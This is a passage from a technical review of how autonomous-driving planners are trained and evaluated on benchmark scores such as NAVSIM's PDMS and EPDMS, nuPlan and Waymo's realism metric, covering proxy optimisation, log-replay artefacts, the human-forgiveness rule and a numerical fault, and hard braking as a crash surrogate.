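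An unusual driving style can still be dangerous if other people misread it. Cornelisse defines human-likeness as blending in, on the assumption that drivers coordinate more easily with a car that behaves as they expect. Giving way from a main road is harmless among copies of the same policy, but a human driver on the side road might hesitate or pull out at the wrong moment. The tests in the 2026 study can only partly detect this, because replayed humans do not react to the car at all, and IDM cars respond to the gap and speed of the vehicle ahead without forming expectations about it. To find out whether an odd but skilful style causes accidents, researchers would need tests with people, or at least with simulated drivers that form expectations about other cars.

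## What happens when the benchmark score becomes the training target?

A study may train on a measure that an earlier study used only for evaluation. Many benchmarks publish their scoring code, and several teams have used that code to train policies that the benchmark later ranked. For these policies, the score is as close to the training objective as a collision count is for a policy trained with a collision penalty, although it looks broader because it combines several kinds of behaviour.

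### How NAVSIM scores a four-second plan

NAVSIM is a benchmark for policies that drive from camera images and, in some cases, laser scans. The policy receives a moment of recorded driving and plans a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then moves the car along that path without letting the policy revise it, with all other road users in log replay. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the benchmark's Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

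PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of the furthest a reference planner could safely get.
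- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any point, the car would hit something within 0.9 seconds by keeping its speed and heading. Otherwise it is 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within limits based on human driving, and 0 otherwise.

A car that passes every test but covers only 80 per cent of the reference distance scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If it also follows another car too closely and fails the TTC test, the score drops to 0.50. If one corner of the car crosses the edge of the drivable area, the score is zero. Under these weights, a car that makes full progress while following too closely gets 7/12, the same score as one that keeps a safe distance but makes no progress.

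The reference planner is PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 nuPlan competition. PDMS comes from the scoring that PDM-Closed uses to choose among its 15 candidate trajectories. Training a policy on PDMS is therefore similar to teaching it to choose as PDM-Closed would, except that PDMS uses the recorded movements of other road users, which PDM-Closed has to predict.

PDM-Closed also affects what a policy must do to outscore a human driver. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the recorded human drivers at 94.8 out of 100 on the test set. They score 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort, and 87.5 for progress, so progress accounts for almost all of the 5.2 points they lose. A policy can therefore outscore them only by getting further in the same four seconds.

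### Three ways to train on it

All three methods start from a fixed list of thousands of candidate paths, which the researchers obtained by clustering recorded drives. Since the other road users never react and the car never changes its plan, a program can score each candidate in each training scene. The policy then learns from the images which candidate to pick.

*Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trained a network to predict the sub-scores of every candidate, along with its closeness to the human driver's path. At test time, the network combines these predictions using weights found by search and picks the best candidate. With a small image network, it reached a PDMS of 86.6, against 84.0 for Transfuser, a policy that only imitates human drivers. The gain came mainly from staying in the drivable area, where the score rose from 92.8 to 96.0, while the collision score hardly changed (97.7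 to 97.6). With a larger image network, Hydra-MDP++ reached 91.0, more than the 89.1 of PDM-Closed, which receives the exact position of every object.

DriveDPO turns the score into preferences between paths. The policy first learns to favour candidates that combine a high PDMS with closeness to the human path. It is then trained with direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. DriveDPO samples 1,024 candidates and takes the one with the best combined rating as the preferred path. The rejected path is the one closest to the human's among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so the policy learns to avoid paths that look human but score poorly. This second stage raised PDMS from 88.8 to 90.0. Using the worst-rated path as the rejected one gave 89.3.

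*ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) dropped human demonstrations and used the score as a reward, in an extended version of PDMS that also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Training compares each of 16,384 candidates with the average and makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. ZTRS scored 45.5 on Navhard, a set of difficult scenes that includes synthetic continuations of recorded ones. The best rival with the same image network scored 42.1.

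Part of that lead comes from the researchers' choice, after training, to halve the policy's list of candidates for Navhard. The same policy scored 43.4 there with the full list and 45.5 with half of it. On the ordinary test set, halving the list lowered the score from 85.3 to 82.0, and the researchers reported the result with the full list. A version trained to imitate human drivers scored 86.2 on the ordinary set, higher than the version trained on the benchmark score.

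### What got worse

A policy can improve its total score while getting worse on one of its components. When Shang and colleagues trained on PDMS alone, the total was 87.2, compared with 82.5 for imitation alone. But the collision score fell from 97.6 to 95.3, so the points lost to at-fault collisions almost doubled, and the time-to-collision score fell from 92.9 to 88.7. The total still rose because the policy was better at staying in the drivable area and travelled further, with progress up from 77.5 to 85.9. Shang and colleagues describe its behaviour as aggressive. The full method, which also uses human examples, avoids this particular loss.

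For measures outside the training target, the Hydra-MDP++ and ZTRS studies both allow a comparison before and after the researchers added the missing measure.

| Measure | Imitation only | Trained on the score without this measure | Measure added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping (Hydra-MDP++) | 67.6 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Driving direction (Hydra-MDP++) | 98.3 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Steadiness between plans (ZTRS) | 80.5 | 53.8 | 77.2 |

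The Hydra-MDP++ study is weak evidence of actual harm, because the losses are small and its imitation scores come from a different network, Transfuser. The results do suggest that a policy can gain on PDMS without improving at lane keeping. Steadiness between successive plans, which was not part of the target, was 97.4, against 95.3 for Transfuser. That gain probably came from a component that lets the network use earlier images, because adding it to an otherwise similar version raised steadiness from 92.3 to 97.7.

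The ZTRS result is much clearer. Steadiness depends on two successive plans, so a reward for a single plan cannot include it. A policy trained on that reward might plan to move left and then, half a second later, to move right. Each plan can score well on its own even if a car following them in turn would sway. Adding a penalty for such reversals restored most of the steadiness but reduced the progress score from 89.3 to 84.1.

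Both teams found a fault that the target had missed and added a measure of it to the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this kind of revision on theoretical grounds, and the policies improved on the added measures. But each addition turns a held-out measure into a trained one, so the next evaluation needs another held-out measure to find faults the target still misses.

Shang and colleagues list their reliance on PDMS as a limitation and write that the score "cannot fully capture all potential risk factors in complex driving scenarios".

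### Training on the realism score

Developers of simulated traffic have also used Waymo's realism score as a training target. The score measures how probable recorded driving is under the simulated behaviour. SMART-R1 and RLFTSim both fine-tune SMART, a network that imitates recorded motion, with the score as a reward.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced SMART-R1, which reinforces simulations that score above 0.77 and discourages those that score below it. A second term in the objective keeps the network close to its earlier behaviour, and a further round of imitation follows. The score describes a whole group of rollouts, so it does not show which of them were good. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) therefore recalculates the group's score with each rollout left out in turn, and rewards that rollout according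 to how much the score drops without it.

On the public leaderboard, SMART-R1 scored 0.7858, compared with 0.7846 for a version of SMART fine-tuned only by imitation. Multiplying the change in each component by its weight shows that about three quarters of this gain came from the two yes-or-no components for collisions and leaving the road. The speed component did not improve.

Both studies also report a displacement error, which neither method rewards reducing. It is the average distance, in metres, between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 simulated ones. SMART-R1's error was 1.2885, the lowest among the leading methods it was compared with. In the study's own smaller experiments, however, the reinforcement step raised realism from 0.7734 to 0.7740 but also increased the displacement error from 1.3982 to 1.4216. The reward probably did not cause this increase, because a second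 round of imitation without reinforcement also raised the error, to 1.4188.

RLFTSim shows a similar pattern, with realism rising from 0.7804 to 0.7830 and displacement worsening from 1.3016 to 1.3150. When Ahmadi and colleagues rewarded low displacement instead, displacement still rose, to 1.3202. They argue that displacement is a poor target once a simulated car has left the recorded path, because suddenly returning to that path in a dangerous situation may not be the most realistic behaviour. The small increase therefore doesn't prove that the traffic got worse, but it leaves the realism gain without independent support.

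In a further experiment in the same study, Ahmadi and colleagues rewarded the network only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. This lowered realism to 0.7786, below the starting point, and gave the largest displacement error of all, 1.3461. They report that the reward did improve its own objective, so the traffic had fewer penalised events but was less realistic, even though collisions and leaving the road make up half of the realism score. They also caution that the score is a proxy, and that results may be levelling off partly because it is inadequate.

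### If the score states what we want, why not optimise it?

There are good reasons to train on the benchmark score. People want cars that avoid collisions, stay on the road, keep a safe distance and reach their destination. If a score measures these things, training on it is the most direct way to get them, and refusing to do so would mean accepting worse driving in exchange for a cleaner test. It is also harder for a policy to score well on PDMS by doing nothing than it is under a collision penalty, because PDMS rewards progress. The policies are still tested on scenes they did not train on.

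The defence depends on how well the score represents good driving, particularly among policies that have trained on it. Li and colleagues report in the Hydra-MDP++ study that NAVSIM's measures agree better with closed-loop tests than displacement errors do. In a closed-loop test, a policy keeps driving and faces the consequences of its earlier actions. Dauner and colleagues studied that agreement using about 150 planners, including 90 versions of one imitation network and 15 settings of the IDM planner. Only the 12 variants of PDM-Closed chose their paths with this kind of scoring. A correlation found among ordinary drivers may weaken once a policy optimises the proxy, as with average speed on the slip road, so closed-loop tests of the trained policies are better evidence.

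ZTRS reports such a test on HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images as the car moves. Without further training, ZTRS scored 28.9 out of 100 overall. GTRS-Dense, a planner that also learns from human examples, scored 28.6, and LTF, an imitation planner, scored 18.0. This supports the defence, although LTF used a smaller image network, which may partly explain its lower score. ZTRS did better than GTRS-Dense on easy scenes (60.8 against 55.5) and hard ones (20.5 against 11.7), but worse on medium (34.2 against 39.0) and extreme ones (11.0 against 14.3). It is hard to conclude from these figures that replacing human examples with the score made driving safer in general.

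HUGSIM also combines route completion with collision, drivable-area, time-to-collision and comfort terms, so it tests the policy in a new setting but with mostly familiar measures. The scores are modest. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced the learned planner in UniAD, a camera-based system, with each of 16 textbook planners given the same scene information. Nine of them beat the learned planner on HUGSIM, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8.

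DriveDPO's closed-loop evidence is more mixed. On the Bench2Drive benchmark, a version trained on that benchmark's own data scored 62.02 for driving, against 59.90 for the best of four rivals, and completed 30.62 per cent of routes successfully, against 30.00. But its comfort score was only 26.79, while two of the rivals reached 43.58 and 46.01. Nearly every policy scores between 99.8 and 100 for comfort on NAVSIM, so that measure could not have revealed the difference. The study does not include a Bench2Drive result for the same policy without the rule-based training, so it is unclear how much that training contributed to the gains or the low comfort score.

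A planner's performance can fall on a new benchmark even if it was not trained on the old benchmark's score. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested planners developed for nuPlan in other cities without retraining them. Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitation, scored 89.87 on nuPlan but between 21.50 and 49.16 in the new cities, where recorded human driving scored between 85.03 and 96.95. Imitation learning can evidently overfit badly too. In one example with many pedestrians, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed drove on and collided, while CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, gave way. This is only one scene, but it is evidence against the idea that learning from a reward generally makes a policy more fragile than imitation does.

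This evidence supports the defence for much of the behaviour that a score measures. Policies trained on PDMS leave the drivable area less often on new scenes, and closed-loop results give some reason to think this benefit persists when the car has to keep driving. The defence does not hold for consistency from one plan to the next, which collapsed when the reward left it out, or for comfort over longer drives, which a four-second test can miss.

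### A simpler reward

*CaRL* uses a simpler reward than the long formulas above. The reward is mainly the share of the route completed, and an infraction either ends the run or reduces the reward by a multiplying factor. Many other driving rewards add up separate terms for progress, position, orientation and so on. *CaRL* reports that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, failed to optimise a popular reward of that kind when it learned from larger batches of experience, but that larger batches helped with the simple reward.

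After training on 300 million samples, CaRL achieved a driving score of 64 on a CARLA benchmark of long routes, well ahead of reinforcement-learning methods with more complex rewards. With 500 million samples and minor adaptations, it reached the nuPlan scores of just over 90 reported earlier.

A simple reward leaves less room for trading one goal against another. For instance, a car cannot make up for poor progress with a comfortable ride, because it earns little reward for anything but progress. But the evaluation is still not independent of the reward. Like the reward, CARLA-style driving scores combine route completion with deductions for infractions, so in CARLA the two are nearly the same. The nuPlan score has more terms, including comfort, so nuPlan results are probably somewhat stronger evidence of skills beyond the reward, although collisions and progress affect both the score and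 the reward.

### Outscoring the human driver

*DriveZero* (2026), a preprint from September, applies reinforcement learning to nuPlan on a larger scale. Its planner, DriveRL, receives the positions of surrounding objects directly and learns by driving in simulations that start from 922,703 recorded scenes. Half the training traffic is log replay and half is IDM cars. The nuPlan tests use the same two kinds of traffic, so even an excellent result would show that the planner copes with new scenes but would be much weaker evidence that it copes with unfamiliar drivers.

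Beating the recorded human on nuPlan is also less of an achievement than it sounds. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that on Val14 with reactive IDM cars, recorded human driving scores 82.05, CaRL 90.60, and Gigaflow, the large self-play system, 93.8. But on Val14 with replayed cars, *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports 93.53 for human driving, above CaRL's 91.3.

The human's path is the same in both tests, and only the surrounding cars differ. A recording cannot brake or steer when an IDM car does something the original driver never faced. On Test14-hard, a selection of difficult nuPlan scenes, this change of traffic lowers the human score from 85.96 to 68.80. Look reports a score of 79.3 for a textbook planner on the reactive version of that set, so a planner can beat the recording by more than ten points without learning from data. A meaningful comparison with human drivers would require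 people to drive in the same simulation, where they could respond to the cars around them.

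## How is recorded human driving used as a yardstick, and where does it mislead?

How a policy should be compared with recorded human driving depends on the policy's purpose. Suppose the recorded drivers brake harder than −3 m/s² ten times per 1,000 kilometres, and a policy does so four times. A simulation of human traffic should match the recorded rate as closely as possible, so this policy is off by six events, the same error as if it had braked hard 16 times. The planner of an autonomous vehicle can aim for a rate far below the human one, so for that purpose the policy's lower rate may well be an improvement.

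### Matching the human rate or beating it

Simulated traffic should match the human rate because traffic that is gentler than real traffic makes the vehicle under test look better than it is. The same reasoning applies to crashes. NeuralNDE, a traffic model from 2023, was designed to reproduce real crash statistics rather than to avoid all crashes. Matching real crash rates takes more data than most driving studies have. The 45 minutes of recordings from Highway 101 can show how often people brake hard there, but they are far too short to give a reliable crash rate.

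For a planner, the human rate of a behaviour such as hard braking is only a rough guide, and a policy can beat it for bad reasons. The 2020 highway experiments by Bhattacharyya and colleagues included a simple baseline that drew its accelerations and turn rates from one fixed distribution, whatever the traffic was doing. Because it only drove straight ahead, it never braked hard and caused many collisions. It would look better than the human drivers if judged by hard braking alone.

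Comfort can mislead in the same way. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) compares a planner called DriveIRL with baselines on recordings from Las Vegas. One baseline followed its lane at a constant speed. It scored 0.992 for comfort, slightly above the recorded human's 0.984, but it ran into a vehicle ahead in about 16 per cent of the test scenes.

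Whose driving was recorded also matters. The Las Vegas recordings show a skilled driver driving the company's own car, while the Highway 101 recordings show whoever was on the road. A careful professional is a demanding standard for a planner, but a traffic model that learned only from such drivers would probably produce traffic that is too easy for the vehicle under test.

### Cars that cannot react

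In log replay, the recorded human has an advantage no policy can share, because the surrounding cars were reacting to that human. In the DriveIRL tests, the human had no collisions and scored a perfect 1.000 for safety. The researchers had also set the thresholds for their measures by examining expert driving, so the perfect score partly reflects how those thresholds were chosen.

A policy that drives differently from the recorded driver can be hit through no fault of its own. Suppose the recorded driver kept going at 10 m/s with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. The policy detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes at 3 m/s². The car behind repeats its recorded motion at 10 m/s, so the gap has shrunk by ½ · 3 · t² metres after t seconds. The gap reaches zero after 3.2 seconds, and the replayed car hits the policy's car at a relative speed of about 9.5 m/s. A real driver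 would almost certainly have braked in that time.

The 2020 highway experiments contain a likely case of this. One baseline driver used the IDM formula to keep its distance and a second rule, MOBIL, to choose its lane. Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that this driver should not collide, yet it collided about as often as their best imitation policy. They suggest that the other vehicles' limited ability to react may explain the collisions. They had also added a little random noise to the driver's acceleration and steering, which could have caused some of the collisions.

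If log replay does produce false collisions, the learned policies probably had some too. Subtracting the rule-based driver's collision rate from theirs would not correct for this, because the number of false collisions depends on how far a car departs from the recorded drive, which differs between policies. A policy that closely imitates the recorded human will have few false collisions, but a more cautious one may have many.

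Log replay can also make a policy look safer than it is. If the recorded human pushed into a gap and another driver made room, the replayed car makes room at the same moment even if the policy being tested is late or hesitant. A real driver might have closed the gap.

### Counting only the collisions the car causes

The usual fix is to count only collisions that the tested car is responsible for. Phan-Minh and colleagues counted only those in which their car hit a vehicle in front of it, because log replay had produced many false rear-end collisions. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), NAVSIM also ignores collisions that are not the tested car's fault.

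Counting only front collisions removes some real failures along with the false ones. A policy that brakes sharply for no reason would cause rear-end crashes on a real road, but the count would omit them. It can also omit crashes in which the car pulls out so close in front of another that the driver behind cannot stop. A rule based on which part of the car was hit cannot distinguish these cases from sensible braking for a pedestrian.

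Phan-Minh and colleagues argue that their safety score is a lower bound because real drivers would react to the car. This is reasonable for their example, a planner that drives more slowly than the recorded human. But when rear collisions don't count, the score could also be too high for a planner that brakes erratically or cuts in.

Policies can rank differently depending on whether we count all the collisions they are involved in or only those they cause. In the comparison described earlier, SMART was involved in more collisions among replayed humans than the policy trained by self-play alone, but it caused fewer. Reporting both numbers takes no extra work, and a large gap between them is a good reason to watch some of the rear-end collisions.

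*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) lets other vehicles react in the second version of NAVSIM by having them follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. Letting vehicles react prevents many false rear-end collisions, but it replaces real drivers' behaviour with a formula that has its own faults.

### False events in the recordings

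The recordings contain errors because a program has usually estimated where everything was. In the Las Vegas data, an automatic perception system labelled the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and the researchers treated its output as the truth. Suppose two cars pass 30 centimetres apart, and the program draws each car's box 20 centimetres too wide on the side facing the other. The boxes then overlap by 10 centimetres, and the simulator registers a false collision.

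Hard braking is even more sensitive to such errors. If a simulator has only positions, it can estimate acceleration from three in a row:

a ≈ (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁) / Δt²

Here xₜ is the position at step t and Δt is the time between steps. At ten steps a second, Δt² is 0.01. If a single position is 2 centimetres too far forward, the estimate changes by −2 × 0.02 / 0.01, or −4 m/s². A car travelling at a steady speed would then appear to brake hard.

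Researchers therefore smooth the recordings first. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used an extended Kalman filter, which combines the noisy measurements with a model of how a car can move. Smoothing removes false spikes but can also flatten real ones, so the measured human rate of hard braking depends partly on the filter's settings.

False events inflate the recorded human rates of crashes and hard braking, so a planner compared with those rates looks better than it is, and a traffic model that learns to match them becomes too dangerous. Both errors matter when the events are rare. In one simulator described earlier, 0.8 per cent of recorded human drives counted as leaving the road, which was higher than the rate for one of the policies under test.

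### Forgiving what the human also did

Cao and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding a forgiveness rule to NAVSIM. Their Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) keeps the general form of PDMS, the benchmark's earlier score. It multiplies four measures (at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights) by a weighted average of five others. The weights are 5 each for progress and time to collision, and 2 each for lane keeping, comfort and steadiness between successive plans.

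Before combining these measures, the program scores the recorded human in the same scene. The rule for each measure m is

filtered score = 1, if the human scores 0 on m
filtered score = the policy's own score on m, otherwise

Suppose a policy passes every test except lane keeping. Its score is 14/16, or 0.875. If the human driver also failed lane keeping in that scene, the failure is excused and the policy's score rises to 1. The effect is much larger for the four multiplying measures, where excusing a failure can raise the score from 0 to 1. The rule does not cover steadiness between plans. *WA-JEPA* (2026) explains that it also applies only to original recorded scenes, not to the synthetic continuations NAVSIM adds.

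Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. Some violations come from errors in the labels, and some are sensible driving, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Without forgiveness, both the policy and the recorded human would lose points for doing the right thing. According to a later study by Guo and colleagues, described below, the designers also warned that the rule could overlook important failures and unusual cases, and called for more research on this trade-off.

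The warning is justified, because the rule excuses any violation of a kind the human also committed, however serious. If the human moved half a metre into the opposite lane to pass a parked van, a policy that stays in that lane for the whole four seconds still passes the direction test. Once the human has failed a test, the program does not check whether the policy failed it for the same reason or to the same extent.

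The rule has also made published scores harder to compare. An early version of the scoring program handled the filtered measures inconsistently, and its maintainers corrected it in September 2025. *DriveFuture* therefore marks scores from the old program with an asterisk. Forgiveness can shift a score by several points with no change in the driving. The released planner GTRS-Dense scores 86.6 without forgiveness and 90.0 with it, and its lane-keeping score rises from 85.8 to 96.5.

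### When the human reference fails by mistake

Forgiveness relies on the human's failures being real, or at least confined to a few scenes. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a set-up in which a numerical fault made the human reference fail almost everywhere.

One test used two policies that receive no information about other road users. The first, Ignore-All, drives straight ahead without knowing the route, while the second follows the route on the map. On any useful metric, both should score well below a policy that can see other cars. On 12,146 test scenes, however, Ignore-All scored 79.6 and the route-following policy 79.2, compared with 74.0 for the recorded human, 73.7 for the imitation planner DiffusionDrive and 67.1 for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed.

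The fault lies in a step between the planned path and the simulated drive. A plan gives a few positions over four seconds, and the simulator has to work out the speeds and steering that would produce them. It does this by solving linear equations with the pseudoinverse. With certain versions of the numerical software, the solution was badly wrong. In one example, the correct initial speed was about 12.5 m/s, but the program returned −491 m/s. In a set of 32 scenes, the planned paths typically ended about 20 metres away and the simulated cars 5 kilometres away.

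The simulator processes the human's recorded path in the same way, so the human reference also left the map and failed the tests for drivable area, direction and lane keeping in nearly every scene. The forgiveness rule treated these failures as evidence that the tests were unfair and passed every policy on all three. On each test, the rule turned Ignore-All's failure into a pass in over 99.9 per cent of scenes.

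Collisions and time to collision were largely unaffected, because a car that leaves the map at very high speed seldom comes near other road users. This may also explain why the blind policy ranked first. It typically strayed 68 kilometres from its planned path, compared with 7 for the human and 4 for PDM-Closed, and it had the fewest at-fault collisions of the three.

With forgiveness on, the broken simulation gave scores in the 60s and 70s, which look like normal results. Switching forgiveness off made the fault obvious, because the human and Ignore-All then each scored 0.00 out of 100 and PDM-Closed scored 0.09.

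Wei and colleagues then tested 450 scenes with forgiveness still on, changing only the method for solving the equations. They also ran the original method with newer versions of the numerical software.

| Method | Ignore-All | Recorded human | PDM-Closed | Scenes where the human failed one of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 100.0% |
| Direct solution | 43.9 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 12.9% |
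| Pseudoinverse for symmetric equations | 45.7 | 66.1 | 59.2 | 9.1% |
| Original, newer software | 12.5 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 0.0% |

All three changes stopped the simulated cars from flying off and put Ignore-All last. The numerical fault was therefore the direct cause, and forgiveness gave policies credit for it. But the changes restored the ranking better than the scores. On the same scenes, the blind policy trails the human by about 20 points with either of the new methods and by 86 points with the newer software. A benchmark with such differences can separate seeing policies from blind ones, but it is a poor basis for comparing two good planners whose scores come from different computers.

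The audit covers one software set-up on one type of computer. Wei and colleagues could not tell how many published results the fault had affected, because few studies report which numerical software they used. At least one result seems sound, because rescoring a published set of plans with the newer software reproduced the reported score of 41.7, while the faulty set-up gave zero.

*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that simulation results can depend on the computer used. On an older Intel processor, none of the paper's 103,288 simulated human drives strayed more than 5.53 metres from the recorded path, and changing the solution method made no difference to the human's scores. On a newer Intel processor, the same program produced different results in all 4,992 scenes, and about half of the values differed in a typical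 scene. Forcing one numerical library to use the older processor's routine removed the difference in all but one scene.

### Forgiveness in the training labels

Guo and colleagues mainly studied a second use of the forgiveness rule, in training. GTRS-Dense chooses among 16,384 candidate paths. Like Hydra-MDP++, it learns to predict how each path would score, using labels that a scoring program has generated in advance. That program applies the forgiveness rule, so if the recorded human scores zero for lane keeping in a scene, it labels all 16,384 candidates as keeping their lane.

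The rule excuses one path at a time in evaluation, but in training it can erase the difference between thousands of good and bad paths at once. Guo and colleagues reran the program without the rule and compared the two sets of labels. In 11,237 of the 103,288 training scenes (10.88 per cent), the rule had erased a distinction that the training would otherwise have used.

Lane keeping accounted for most of this. A candidate fails that test if, outside junctions, it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds. In the scenes where the rule applied, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates had typically failed before the program marked them all as passes.

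Many of these candidates strayed much further from the centre of the route than the human did. The greatest distance was typically 6.09 metres for the forgiven candidates and 1.43 metres for the human. Even when Guo and colleagues used the human's own path as the centre line, 64 per cent of the forgiven candidates still failed. The rule was intended to excuse a driver who moves over for an obstacle, but it also excused paths far from the one the human drove.

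The effect on the planner is smaller than these figures suggest, because 82.4 per cent of the forgiven candidates also failed at least one other test, such as staying in the drivable area. The planner can still learn to avoid those candidates. The other 17.6 per cent failed only lane keeping among these tests.

### How well does the planner recognise good lane keeping?

To see whether the missing distinctions affected the finished planner, Guo and colleagues measured how well it ranked candidates by lane keeping, using the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of ranking. For two candidates picked at random from the same scene, one that actually keeps its lane and one that does not, the AUC is the probability that the planner gives the first a higher lane-keeping score, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

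The median AUC was 0.7095 on test scenes where the human had failed lane keeping, compared with 0.9807 on other scenes with a similar number of failing candidates. Given one passing and one failing candidate from a typical scene, the planner therefore ranked the failing one higher about 29 per cent of the time if the human had failed, and about 2 per cent of the time otherwise.

Even among scenes matched by the number of failing candidates, those where a human leaves the lane could be harder in other ways. Guo and colleagues checked this with the planner's ranking for drivable area, whose labels the rule had never changed. If the scenes were harder in general, that ranking should have been worse too. After they allowed for it, a gap of 0.24 remained, so general difficulty explains little of the difference. A second planner trained on the same labels showed a similar pattern, with AUCs of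 0.6627 and 0.9761.

### Retraining with the original labels

Guo and colleagues then trained the released planner for another 300 steps, once with the published labels and once with the labels from before forgiveness. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds. The labels from before forgiveness raised the AUC on the forgiven test scenes by 0.11 to 0.13, to between 0.82 and 0.84. This supports the view that forgiveness caused part of the gap, although the ranking was still worse on those scenes than on others.

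The driving also changed. The table compares the original labels with the published ones, scored without forgiveness. The first group is the 1,816 test scenes where the human scored zero on at least one of five measures.

| Change with the original labels | Scenes where the human failed | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | +2.5 to +3.5 points | +0.3 to +0.7 points |
| Steadiness between plans | −6.3 to −7.6 points | −0.8 to −2.1 points |
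| Total score | No clear change | No clear change |

The retrained planner kept to its lane better, but its consecutive plans were inconsistent more often. This result does not show that it became safer overall. The original labels include the errors and justified manoeuvres that forgiveness was meant to excuse, so some of the lane-keeping gain may come from staying in the lane when a sensible driver would move over. On the scenes where the human failed, the retrained planner's paths were also 5 to 8 centimetres further from the human's on average.

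The experiment was short, though a longer run of 530 steps gave the same pattern. It also started from a planner that had already learned from the forgiven labels. Training from the beginning with the original labels might have a larger or different effect. Guo and colleagues tested only one planner this way, on one benchmark.

Removing forgiveness entirely could leave the planner with nothing to choose between in some scenes. Guo and colleagues applied the planner's own selection formula to the stricter labels and found 1,589 training scenes in which it would exclude all 16,384 candidates. A compromise is to ignore a measure wherever the human failed it, instead of marking every candidate as a pass. When they trained the planner this way, lane keeping improved by 0.2 to 0.3 points across all test scenes, but not clearly on the scenes where the human had failed.

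The lane-keeping gain would barely have shown up in the benchmark's own scores. With forgiveness switched on, the scoring program passes both versions of the planner wherever the human left the lane, so the gain on the scenes where the human had failed shrank from about 3 points to between 0.1 and 0.5.

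## Is a car that brakes hard less often a safer car?

Drivers often brake hard because they noticed a danger late, but braking hard may also prevent a crash. Whether a car becomes safer as it brakes hard less often therefore depends on the reason for the change. Researchers still count hard braking because crashes are usually too rare to measure quickly.

### Hard braking as a stand-in for crashes

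*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with hard braking by cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car phone software. It reports hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as reported crashes. A shorter account of the same work, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026), gives the threshold for hard braking as −3 m/s², the same as in RAIL's penalty.

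For each road segment, the researchers modelled the number of crashes as the distance driven there multiplied by a crash rate:

crash rate = exp(β₀ + β₁ · log(hard-braking rate) + other terms)

The other terms cover features such as road type, number of lanes and ramps. The estimate of β₁ was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, and both were statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, a segment with twice as much hard braking and the same other features had a crash rate about 17 per cent higher in Virginia but only about 1.4 per cent higher in California.

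The link between hard braking and crashes also comes from comparing roads rather than drivers. One of the worst segments is a freeway merge in California where hard braking is about 70 times as frequent as on the state's average freeway, and where a crash happened about every six weeks for a decade. Traffic joining and leaving the freeway there has to cross at speed within about 100 metres. A car that braked more gently would still face the same merging traffic. Arora and Li therefore draw no conclusions about how risky a driving style is independent of location.

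There is less evidence for individual drivers. The AAA Foundation's *Predictors of Rapid Deceleration Events among Older Drivers* (2020) says only that hard braking "may be related to driving safety".

Li and colleagues cite two conditions that earlier researchers proposed for using near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes. Near-crashes should have similar causes to crashes, and the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated. The regression tests only the correlation, and a training penalty can change the causes.

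### Two ways to brake less

A car penalised for hard braking can lower its penalty either by avoiding the short gaps and late reactions that lead to emergencies or by braking less in an emergency.

Suppose that over some distance a car meets 200 emergencies where only hard braking can prevent a crash. It brakes hard in 95 per cent of them and crashes in the rest. It also brakes hard 20 times for no good reason.

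| | Hard brakes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 210 | 10 |
| The car gets into half as many emergencies | 115 | 5 |
| The car brakes hard in half as many of its emergencies | 115 | 105 |
| The car stops braking for no reason | 190 | 10 |

Hard brakes fall by 45 per cent in both the second and third rows, but crashes halve in one and rise more than tenfold in the other. The last row has the smallest fall in hard brakes and no change in these crashes, though braking hard less often may prevent some rear-end collisions.

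A collision penalty should discourage the response in the third row, because the policy then loses reward for the crashes too. How well this works depends on the sizes of the two penalties. In RAIL, the penalty for hard braking is half the collision penalty at each timestep, but an emergency stop lasts for many timesteps. Under the binary version, two seconds of hard braking incur a penalty of 20 × R/2, or 10R, the same as a collision in which the cars overlap for a full second. Leaving aside the critic's score and the discounting of later rewards, a brief sideswipe could therefore be penalised less than the braking needed to avoid it.

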